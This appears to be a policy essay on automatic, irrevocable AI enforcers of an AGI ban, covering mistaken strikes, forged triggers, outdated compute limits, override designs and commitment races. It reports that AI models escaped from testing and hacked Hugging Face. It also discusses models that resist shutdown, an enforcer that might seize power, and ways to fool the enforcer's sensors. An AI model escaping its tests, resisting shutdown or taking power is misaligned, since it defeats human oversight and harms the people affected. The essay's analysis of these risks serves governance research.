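Governments also attack the innocent, so the fair comparison is between two kinds of enforcement that both make mistakes. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply with its obligation to disarm. Inspectors returned and found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq was hiding them, failed to win the Council's approval for a war, and invaded in March 2003 anyway. The US-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

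This false positive involved no machine, and deadlock in the Security Council did not prevent it. States determined to act bypassed the Council, much as a state could under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which lets a member act first and face review later.

A preset rule might have done better, depending on its trigger. A rule that required inspectors to find a forbidden weapon would not have led to an attack. But the Security Council's resolution also counted false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate, as a further "material breach". Inspectors found that the declaration left many questions open, so a machine programmed with that test might have attacked too.

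Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, later told American interrogators that he had resisted inspections partly because he didn't want Iran to see how weak Iraq was. A state with no secret AI project could have a similar reason to let its rivals suspect one. Human analysts misread this behaviour in 2003, and a machine that learned from past cases could easily make the same mistake.

People can become more careful after wrongly attacking a country. When the British parliament voted against strikes on Syria in 2013, many of its members had the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind. Their caution made the threat against Syria less credible. An irrevocable enforcer that had wrongly attacked a country in 2003 would have been just as credible in 2013, but it would have applied the same faulty standard of evidence.

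### Provoked and forged triggers

Some of the evidence against Iraq came from people who set out to deceive. A defector code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and said years later that he had wanted to bring down Saddam. Someone also forged documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. UN nuclear inspectors exposed the forgery on 7 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, while governments could still have changed course. An irrevocable enforcer that acted as soon as it received the documents would already have punished Iraq by then.

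An AI enforcer would give forgers a stronger motive, because deceiving it would trigger an attack on a rival that they would never dare to make openly. A published rule would also show them what to imitate. They could feed false power readings to the enforcer's sensors, or smuggle chips into a rival's territory and then report them.

Suppose a state gains 10 if it uses a forgery to trick the enforcer into disabling a rival's main data centre, and loses 20 if the trick fails and others find out. With a 30% chance of success, it would lose 11 on average, so it won't try. If it can rehearse on a private copy of the enforcer until it has a 90% chance, it would gain 7 on average. The enforcer's makers would normally respond to a successful forgery by fixing the flaw it exploited, but they could not do so if the enforcer were irrevocable.

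A forger can also create a real violation by breaking into someone else's data centre and starting a forbidden training run there. The intruder might be an AI system acting without orders. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such a system started a forbidden run on a victim's chips, switching off the chips would be the right response, since the run would be dangerous whoever started it. Sanctions or a missile strike would punish the victim. This is another reason to prefer denial to punishment, but denial doesn't help against false readings, where there is no dangerous run to stop.

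A state might deliberately provoke the enforcer into acting against it. If the enforcer shut down a hospital's computers in front of television cameras, the state could use the footage to argue that everyone should leave the treaty.

### Rules that go out of date

Even if nobody could deceive the enforcer, the limit it enforces would gradually become the wrong one. The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because of what such runs might produce, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computation.

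California's AI safety law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, shows how quickly this can happen. According to the National Law Review, the law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had needed less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A new company that trained only models like these would fall outside the law.

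Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some supporters of limits on computation. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls it really bad news for most proposed agreements of this kind, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more computation. He guesses that the newest training methods cut the computation needed by about a factor of three, so matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. That would delay the problem by a year or two at recent rates of progress.

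Estimates of those rates vary widely. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6-fold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, their estimate was 9-fold.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress. They trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

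The table shows how much computation it would take today to match a future run at the 10²⁴ limit, assuming governments freeze that limit now.

| Yearly improvement | After three years | After five years | Time until a run at the limit matches one of 10²⁶ FLOP today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| 3-fold (Barnett's low figure) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |
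| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold (Barnett's high figure) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 7.8 × 10³² | 1.1 years |

At the 6-fold rate, a developer could legally match many of the best models of 2026 in under three years. Hidden projects would benefit as well. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips today takes two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of progress, the same cluster could match the result of that run in three to four days.

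Small projects may not gain that much, because many new training methods help large runs much more than small ones, and some make small runs worse, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The slow rate that Patel and Han measured may therefore be a better guide to what a hidden cluster could achieve. But chips are getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, and concludes that monitoring must either cover more computing power over time or start out broad.

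The draft treaty's restrictions on research into more efficient methods should slow all of this down. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. He also warns that researchers could move to states that are hard to monitor, and that restrictions on people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. A frozen limit would last longer under an effective treaty than the table suggests, but nobody knows how much longer.

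Designers could try to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency by having the limit fall automatically, say 6-fold each year. If efficiency actually rose 3-fold a year, the limit would be 32 times too strict after five years, and the enforcer would be shutting down harmless work. If it rose 9-fold, the limit would be almost 8 times too loose. Estimates of the rate can also be badly wrong. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that efficiency in image recognition had doubled every 16 months. A designer who relied on that figure in 2020 would have lowered the limit about 13-fold by 2025, whereas the central estimate for today's general models implies a fall of nearly 7,800-fold.

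The pace may also have changed recently. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Other measures of capability have not accelerated to the same extent, and researchers disagree about why.

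A limit could use a measure other than computation, but that measure would also become outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt shared limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would have treated all three as equally capable. It might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems.

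Anthropic would instead combine tests with independent evaluators who have access to the company's internal processes. The tests would cover the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much of AI development is done by AI. This approach seems likely to stay useful longer than any single number because people would keep revising the tests, but that also makes it a poor fit for an enforcer that nobody may revise.

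California can change its law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. State officials must also review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates. Their first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so some leading models had fallen below the law's limit before its first scheduled review.

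A sufficiently intelligent enforcer could keep its goal fixed and update the limit itself. Its makers would then have to trust its interpretation of the goal in circumstances they had never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme way to avoid this problem, in which an institution halts technological and social progress so that its original values always give a clear answer. An enforcer that did this would keep its limit from becoming outdated by preventing the rest of the world from changing.

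### Losing the option to allow safe AGI

A ban can also become outdated because it has worked. Governments might restrain AGI for 30 years while researchers learn how to build it safely. An irrevocable ban would then block the new medicines, cheap energy and other benefits that people had been waiting for.

In the second example, automation produced a gain of 4 units a year and a loss of 0.9, for a net benefit of 3.1 a year, or 93 over 30 years. Suppose that after those 30 years, safe AGI would bring benefits worth 5 units a year. If the enforcer kept forbidding it, the lost benefits would cancel out the enforcer's entire contribution in less than 19 years. The enforcer might last far longer, perhaps for the millions of years that *AGI and Lock-in* considers feasible. The paper recognises that such a long-lived institution could threaten humanity's whole future if its values were badly chosen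 and too inflexible. It also suggests that hardly anyone may want to build an institution whose goal they could not change later.

Deterrence doesn't seem to require permanence on that scale. Patell and Guest point out that an American guarantee of restraint may only need to last until the strategic situation changes. Similarly, a violator planning a five-year project cares whether the enforcer will act during those five years, and gains nothing from learning that it may shut down in fifty. An enforcer with an expiry date could therefore keep much of its deterrent effect.

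Defenders of irrevocability can reply that somebody has to decide when AGI has become safe. Developers would gain a great deal by declaring it safe, and some would do so too early. If a convincing argument could switch off the enforcer, a violator could work on producing one, perhaps with the help of a persuasive AI system. A government tired of the ban might accept a weak argument. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows how those who set a limit tend to find reasons to revise it just as it starts to constrain them. These risks are reasons to make the decision slow and demanding, but they do not show that nobody should ever be able to make it.

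### Two irreversible errors

The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that losing to an unsafe AGI is irreversible too. Barnett rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Training also produces many saved copies, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

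A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown would be even worse. Barnett cites research on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics on the ground, and warns that even these might fail. He adds that nobody knows exactly where the point of no return lies, so waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. This favours a sensitive trigger, but it will also produce more false positives.

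The result of the second example is very different if a successful violation could end humanity, so that its harm is 10,000 instead of 100. Cutting the yearly chance from 5% to 1% then prevents 400 units of harm a year, while wrongful actions add only 4.9 units even at the 10% rate. The benefit is still far larger than the added harm if wrongful actions carry a serious risk of war. If one in a hundred led to a nuclear exchange with a harm of 5,000, the average harm of a wrongful action would double to 100, and the added harm would still be less than 10 units a year.

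These figures support automatic enforcement, but they don't show that it has to be irrevocable. Suppose an enforcer that people could retire deterred violations slightly less, so the yearly chance of a successful violation was 2% instead of 1%. Humanity would have a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without a disaster, compared with 74% under the irrevocable enforcer and 21% under political enforcement. If AGI could be built safely after that, people could retire the revocable enforcer and build it, but the irrevocable one would still stop them. On these numbers, the irrevocable enforcer is the better choice only if life without AGI is worth at least three-quarters as much as life with it.

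Many people might reasonably choose the irrevocable enforcer for the first 30 years. But if careless developers keep trying, a 1% yearly risk of disaster leaves only about a 10% chance of avoiding one for 230 years. A permanent ban therefore has to be almost perfect, while a temporary one only has to hold until safe AGI, or some other advance, can end the danger.

The calculation also leaves out the danger that the irrevocable enforcer, an AI system able to overpower any violator, might seize power itself, and nobody could switch it off.

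## Arrangements between full automation and political choice

Deterrence rarely requires that a response be certain. With a prize of 10, a loss of 20 and 80% detection, a potential violator complies if it expects enforcement in more than 42% of detected cases. The states behind an AI enforcer could therefore keep the power to stop it, and even spare half of the violators it caught, without making cheating worthwhile. They could spare almost none if the prize were 100 and the loss 30, because at the same detection rate a potential violator would comply only if it expected enforcement in more than 96% of detected cases.

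How much control people can keep over enforcement depends on when a violator expects them to use it. Economists have studied this problem in detail because governments face it when they try to limit inflation.

### A rule that gives way in emergencies

A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise. Once workers have agreed their wages for the year, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and firms hire more people. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets high inflation and no extra jobs. One remedy is to hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and whom the government cannot overrule. But this banker will loosen policy too little in a severe recession.

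*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) proposes that the government appoint such a banker but keep the right to dismiss them at some loss to itself. In an ordinary recession, the government would lose more than it gained by dismissing the banker, who can therefore set policy freely. In an extreme recession, it would gain more than it lost, so the banker loosens policy to avoid dismissal.

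Britain has a similar arrangement. The Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances" (Mihov and Sibert, 2002, *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*).

Governments that vote to override an AI enforcer could also face a penalty, such as forfeiting a deposit. In the earlier game, the council loses 10 if a violation stands and 15 if enforcement goes ahead. Suppose it loses a further 12 if it overrides the enforcer. The 12 is invented, as are the sizes of the mistakes and of the nuclear threat below.

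| What the enforcer is responding to | Council's loss if enforcement goes ahead | Council's loss if it overrides | Does it override? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real violation | 15 | 22 | No |
| A serious mistake | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| A minor mistake | 8 | 12 | No |
| A real violation by a state that threatens nuclear retaliation | 50 | 22 | Yes |

The first three rows work much as Lohmann intended, with the council leaving ordinary cases alone, tolerating small mistakes and correcting large ones. The comparison with inflation fails in the last row because a violator can deliberately create an emergency by threatening a war, whereas nobody causes a recession as a strategy. The council could withstand this threat if an override cost more than 40, but then it would not correct the serious mistake either.

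A better design would make the penalty for an override depend on the reason for it. There could be no penalty if inspectors confirmed that the site was complying with the limits, and a very large one if the council merely feared the consequences of enforcement. The violator would then have to deceive the inspectors as well as frighten the council.

Mihov and Sibert doubt that governments could set up even Lohmann's simpler version properly. That version assumes that a government can choose exactly the banker's preferences and the penalty for an override. The public must also believe that the government would intervene in a real emergency, and only then. Since nobody can define "extreme" precisely, an opportunistic government may call a mild problem an emergency. A council that wanted to spare an ally could do the same.

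### When people expect the exception

An override can also fail because people expect it to be used. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studies governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but may change it in a crisis, at some political penalty. In the model, the right penalty can produce the best possible mix of discipline and flexibility. But the same penalty can also produce a much worse outcome, in which workers expect a devaluation and demand higher wages. This causes unemployment, which makes devaluation more tempting. Even if the government holds firm, unemployment stays high for as long as workers doubt it. Obstfeld finds that this outcome can be far worse than fixing the rate irrevocably.

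Something similar could happen with an AI enforcer that the council can override at a loss of 8. If one state cheats, the council loses 15 by letting enforcement proceed and 18 by overriding it, so it does not override. But if three states expect an override and all cheat together, the council would lose 45 through enforcement and 38 through a single override covering all three. It therefore overrides, as the states expected. If they had expected it to let enforcement proceed, none of them would have cheated.

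An override cost above 15 would prevent this outcome, but it would also leave more mistakes uncorrected and might deter governments from joining the treaty. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives the cost of breaking a strong commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid making one.

The penalty for an override also has to fall on the people who decide on it. Obstfeld argues that a penalty spread over the whole of society won't give a policymaker the right incentives, and suggests cutting the policymaker's salary and putting the money into the government's budget. By the same reasoning, if governments that vote for an override forfeit a deposit, the money should go to the treaty's other members. Otherwise the override would harm the states that wanted to keep enforcing the limits.

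### Leaving discretion above a floor

Lohmann's government can break its rule if it accepts a penalty. Another approach forbids some choices absolutely and leaves the rest free. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos 2006) works out which choices to forbid when a person wants to save money but expects to be tempted to spend it.

The person has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. How much they need the money now is θ, which is high if, say, the roof leaks. Before learning θ, they want to maximise the average of

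θ × *U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*),

where *U* and *W* are the satisfaction they get from spending and saving. When the time comes to choose, they instead maximise

θ × *U*(*c*) + β × *W*(*k*),

where β is between 0 and 1. A lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. If they forbid themselves any choice in advance, they cannot fix the roof. If they keep every option, they will overspend whatever happens.

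Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings. Suppose θ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. A tempted person with a θ of 1.3 wants to spend as much as an untempted person with a θ of 1.3 / 0.8, or about 1.6. No real need is that great, so the excess must come from temptation, and the rule can safely forbid it. Lower levels of spending could come from either temptation or real need, so the person has to trade off preventing one against allowing for the other.

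The minimum starts to bind when θ reaches β times the average of all needs above that point. If θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum binds in 27% of cases when β is 0.9, 50% when β is 0.8 and 86% when β is 0.6. When β is 0.5 or lower, the best rule leaves no choice.

For a simple minimum with complete freedom above it to be the best possible rule, the sum *F*(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × *f*(θ) must also never fall as θ rises towards the point where the minimum binds. Here *F*(θ) is the share of cases in which the need is θ or less, and *f*(θ) is the density of cases at θ. Many common distributions satisfy this condition. When one doesn't, a better rule might forbid some middle choices too.

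The founders of an AI treaty resemble someone who sets a savings rule, and a later council resembles the person tempted to break it. The council may have good reasons for leniency that it can't prove to anyone else, such as secret intelligence, but it will also be tempted to avoid trouble. The treaty's equivalent of a minimum savings requirement is a minimum response that nobody can waive, with the council free to decide on anything harsher. If the founders expect a timid council, they should set a higher minimum.

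The automatic minimum can provide most of the deterrence. Suppose the enforcer always stops a detected project, so the violator loses 2 in chips and effort. The council then decides whether to impose sanctions that would add 18 to that loss. With a prize of 10 and an 80% chance of detection, the violator is deterred if its average loss when caught is above 2.5. A 3% chance of sanctions is enough. If the council also decided whether to stop the project, it would have to stop the project and impose sanctions in more than 42% of detected cases.

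Amador and colleagues also point out that the trade-off disappears if outsiders can verify the saver's need, because the rule can then include an exception for it. A treaty should therefore make an exception for every excuse that inspectors can check, and limit the council's discretion over the rest. But nobody else in their model reacts to the saver's choices. Such reactions matter a great deal for a treaty, because a violator studies the council's discretion and plans around it.

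### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling showed that a threat can work even when its maker isn't sure to carry it out. He imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until they might die in a crash, and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat works even though the driver would not deliberately kill them both, because at high speed the driver might crash by accident. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat.

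Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires the final decision to lie partly outside the threatener's control. A government that says it may respond admits that it may choose not to, and its opponent will guess that it won't. But if a crisis could escalate through accident, panic or misunderstanding, the opponent has to fear war even with a government that wants to avoid it.

A threat of this kind has to meet two conditions. Let *X* be the violator's loss from a response, as a multiple of its prize. The threat deters if

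*d* × *r* > 1 / (1 + *X*),

which is the usual condition for deterrence in another form. The second condition concerns the threat's maker. Let *P* be the chance that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its strength, for instance because the violator never hears of it. Let *Y* be the extra harm that the maker suffers by responding, as a multiple of what it gains when deterrence works. The threat is worth making only if

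*d* × *r* < (1 − *P*) / (*P* × *Y*).

Suppose that the prize is 10 and the loss 20, so *X* is 2 and *d* × *r* must be above 0.33. Suppose also that the response is a missile strike on a nuclear power, which would do the council 200 of harm on top of the damage from the violation. Successful deterrence saves the council 10, so *Y* is 20. If *P* is 10%, *d* × *r* must be below 0.9 / 2, or 0.45. With 80% detection, *r* must therefore be between 0.42 and 0.56. A threat with an *r* of 0.45 leaves the council 1.8 better off on average than no threat, while a guaranteed response (an *r* of 1) leaves it 7 worse off. If *P* were 20%, the upper limit on *d* × *r* would fall to 0.2, which is below the 0.33 needed to deter, so no threat of a strike would be worth making.

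The risk of mistaken strikes imposes another limit. Schelling notes that a watchdog keen enough to bite intruders may also bite innocent passers-by. Ignoring *P* for now, suppose a complying state is *a* times as likely to be struck as a violator. The threat is then worth making only if *d* × *r* is below 1 / (*a* × (1 + *Y*)). In the example, this limit is 0.48 if *a* is a tenth. If *a* is a fifth, the limit falls to 0.24, which is too low to deter anyone.

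An AI enforcer could create the element of chance with a real lottery. Schelling observed that a government can't just announce that its readiness for all-out war has risen from 2% to 7%, but has to do something that makes events harder to control. A machine could draw a random number each day and strike if it matched a preset number. With a 2% chance of a strike each day, a violator that stopped after five days would have run about a 10% risk of being struck, while one that continued for 30 days would have run about a 45% risk. This resembles Schelling's series of tripwires, each more likely than the last to start a war. A violator that went a month without being struck would have no reason to think the next month safer.

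A lottery makes sense only for a response that is too large to scale down. In Schelling's model, halving the chance of a punishment has the same effect as halving its size, so a council that can impose small sanctions doesn't need to use a lottery to impose large ones. A lottery also suits punishment much better than denial. If the enforcer disabled only 45% of the forbidden projects it found, the other 55% could go on to build AGI.

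### Contests of resolve

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns Schelling's idea into a model of a crisis between nuclear powers. The longer the crisis lasts, the greater the risk that it ends in a nuclear strike, and each side decides how long to hold on. Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk it would accept in order to prevail. If it gains *w* by prevailing, loses *s* by giving in and loses *D* in a disaster, its resolve is

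(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *D*).

A state with *w* = 10, *s* = 10 and *D* = 1,000 would accept a risk of up to 2%. If giving in let a rival build AGI, and the state therefore suffered a loss of 100, it would accept a risk of up to 11%.

Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks. The state willing to run the greater risk wins, but both states run the risk up to the point where the loser gives up. A state that knew it would lose would not bid, so crises happen only when the two sides are unsure which is more resolute. Even then, states are usually cautious. In one of Powell's illustrations, a state that would accept a 10% risk to be certain of winning runs a risk of about 1.5%.

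A violator that believes an enforcer is irrevocable has no reason to start a contest, because it knows the enforcer will never back down. The outcome is just as predictable when a council has no will to act, since the violator goes ahead unopposed. An override that the council might or might not use makes the outcome uncertain, and this is when Powell expects crises. The violator may think that one more threat will persuade the council to stop the enforcer, while the council thinks that the violator is about to give up. A partly automatic arrangement can therefore deter well on average and still produce more dangerous confrontations than either extreme.

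### Binding the strongest state

Patell and Guest consider partial commitments for a different purpose, making American promises of restraint believable. Their three most ambitious mechanisms bind the United States itself, whereas an AI enforcer mainly threatens states that break a ban. A treaty between great powers needs both kinds of constraint, because each signatory wants the enforcer to deter the others and wants protection from whoever controls it.

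The first mechanism is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States loses if it breaks its promise. A fixed return date would be a mistake, because an aggressive government could behave well until it had its deposit back. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips as a deposit that could stay in escrow indefinitely. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation.

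The right size for the deposit is hard to determine. In Patell and Guest's model of penalties for breaking a promise, an aggressive state holds back only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. A sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. They suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The depositor might also take its property back by force, although it would have to attack the host and its other target at the same time.

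Escrow could also help enforce limits on AI. If a forbidden project is worth 100 to a state and monitors catch 80% of violations, a deposit of more than 125, forfeited if the state is caught, would deter it even if nobody could stop the project. If the deposit consists of chips held abroad, the host can also switch them off without attacking anyone's territory. That makes retaliation less likely, so the council would risk less by acting. But a state planning to cheat will keep its best chips at home.

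The second mechanism is the active shield, which in Patell and Guest's version is a weapon with built-in constraints that prevent its owner from using it to attack first. Rivals would have to know that the constraints were real, and that the owner had few unconstrained weapons. Each side would also have a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to manipulate. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapon, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think a limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to agree on and harder to manipulate, since the weapon has to detect only its own location. A similar limit could confine an enforcer's weapons to the sites of large data centres. This would calm some fears of conquest, although it wouldn't prevent an attack on a lawful data centre.

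Under automatic degradation, the third mechanism, a state's own assets lock or destroy themselves if it strikes first. For example, a switch might cut the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest are unsure whether anyone should be able to interrupt the degradation, because a state that has become dominant may use the interruption to escape its punishment, but a false alarm that nobody can stop could be disastrous.

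To disarm a shield, an enemy has to hide the evidence of its attack, perhaps by jamming a signal, whereas to set off automatic degradation it has to forge evidence of an attack that never happened. Patell and Guest suggest that jamming is often easier than forging a properly authenticated message, but that physical sensors such as radar may be easier to fool with false signals than to blind completely. An AI enforcer is vulnerable to both kinds of attack, because a violator wants to hide its own project and may also want to frame a rival.

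### How a violator would attack each override

The simplest compromise is a delay with a veto, in which the enforcer announces its planned action, waits for a fixed period and acts unless the council objects. The delay gives people time to expose forged evidence or a faulty sensor, but it also gives the violator time to bargain by offering to hand over some of its chips, threatening war or asking for a few more days to explain itself. If the council has a 5% chance of giving in each day, *r* is 0.49 after two weeks and 0.34 after three, so the longer delay would no longer deter a violator with a prize of 10 and a loss of 20. The project also continues during the delay, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the draft treaty's upper limit on training in less than two weeks. Keeping the chips off during the delay would make it much safer.

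A violator would find it harder to win over several rival governments than a single leader. Suppose five governments vote independently on each override. Each has a 90% chance of voting to correct a real mistake and a 30% chance of voting to spare a real violator.

| Votes needed to override | Chance of correcting a mistake | Chance of sparing a violator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
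| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Unanimity looks too strict a requirement for cancelling a shutdown, but requiring four votes out of five has two weaknesses. First, a violator would try to make the votes depend on one another. A threat of nuclear war would frighten all five governments at once, and a violator with two close allies on the council would need only two more votes. Second, if two members would welcome the shutdown of a competitor's data centres, the other three could not cancel it, even if the competitor had broken no limits.

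The members' terms matter too. Mihov and Sibert model a committee of two central bankers who each serve two periods, with a newcomer joining every period. Some bankers always vote for zero inflation, while others want to respond to economic shocks. In their first period, the flexible bankers may vote like the strict ones to gain a reputation for toughness, unless the shock is large. The committee therefore tends to stay firm in normal times and respond to emergencies, without anyone having to define an emergency. An override panel might behave the same way. But flexible bankers no longer need a reputation in their second and final period, so a violator would wait until several panel members were about to leave.

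Another option is for enforcement to stand unless the council votes it down, as in the snapback of sanctions on Iran. A violator could no longer rely on a deadlock, so it would ask for repeated votes. If it has a 5% chance of winning each monthly vote, it has a 71% chance of winning at least one within two years. The treaty could allow only one vote on each case unless inspectors found new evidence. The violator would then look for a procedural objection, such as that nobody had validly triggered enforcement.

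Reversible first steps reduce the harm from mistakes, so the enforcer can act sooner and on weaker evidence. Chips with built-in controls could lock themselves when they passed a limit and unlock after an inspection. The lock would be the minimum response that nobody could waive, and the council could decide later whether to destroy the chips or impose sanctions. A violator might set off the lock repeatedly to learn what the enforcer detects. It might also overwhelm the inspectors with forged alarms. If they can clear ten sites a week, alarms at 200 innocent sites would keep some of them locked for 20 weeks, and their owners would press the council to unlock everything at once. A lock with a time limit is weaker still, since the violator can wait for it to end. The enforcer may have no reversible step to take against a hidden project in a nuclear-armed state.

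An expiry date prevents a mistaken rule from lasting forever, but it also lets a violator time a project so that the enforcer is likely to expire before the project is detected. Suppose a project takes five years and monitors have an 80% chance of detecting it in that time, or about 28% in each year that it remains hidden. Assume also that detection always triggers a response, and that a violator gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it is caught. A project that begins two years before the enforcer expires has a 47% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter the violator. One that begins a year before expiry has only a 28% chance, which is not enough. States could reduce this problem by keeping the enforcer running until they vote to end it, with five years' notice. A violator could still exploit the final year, but only after governments had chosen to let the ban lapse. If they had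 not, the violator would first have to persuade them to give notice, perhaps by arguing that AGI had become safe.

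## How rival commitments can race and collide

A treaty with one enforcer requires the great powers to agree on its rules. If they can't, or if one of them gets tired of negotiating, a state might build its own enforcer and write rules that suit itself. Its rivals could do the same, and their credible threats may then conflict with one another.

In 1960, Kahn expected the Soviets to answer the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine and its criminal code with a machine and code of their own, after a "rather hectic race" to publish first. He thought the two codes would almost have to be incompatible, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the opponent from building a Doomsday Machine.

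If the American machine is running before the Soviets start on theirs, the code may work, since building a second machine would be suicidal. But if the two sides build their machines at the same time, each will already have broken the other's first rule by the time they switch them on.

AI enforcers could collide for the same reason. An enforcer able to police the whole world might be the kind of AI that a ban forbids, so an American rule against powerful Chinese AI systems would cover a Chinese enforcer, and vice versa. Goertzel's AI Nanny would try to prevent any technology that threatened its work, which would surely include a second Nanny. Enforcers could also clash over the details of their rules. One might stop all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while another protects its owner's right to train up to 10²⁵ FLOP and treats interference as an attack.

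### The pressure to commit early

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a general version of Kahn's race. The argument concerns consequentialists, Kokotajlo's term for agents that choose entirely by the consequences they expect. They don't care how a situation came about, even if someone created it by bullying them. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless they expect that doing so would invite many more.

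In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can only swerve or crash, so each driver wants to throw out the wheel first. Kokotajlo argues that consequentialists have the same incentive in many negotiations, because whoever commits first can largely control those who commit later. Each would make a better commitment after learning more about the world and its rivals, but a rival may commit in the meantime. Kokotajlo therefore expects them to commit much sooner than would be best for them as a group.

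A state can move first without being the first to finish its enforcer. Suppose state A predicts what state B's future enforcer will do, perhaps by stealing the plans, and designs its own enforcer to avoid a clash. B has in effect moved first, even if it finishes its enforcer years after A does. A might have done better not to look at the plans. This is awkward for arms control, where states usually try to learn more about one another.

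Even commitments against bullying can cause a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. They disagree slightly about which demands are reasonable, because one uses the Nash bargaining solution and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Economists regard both as serious accounts of a fair deal. When the AGIs meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

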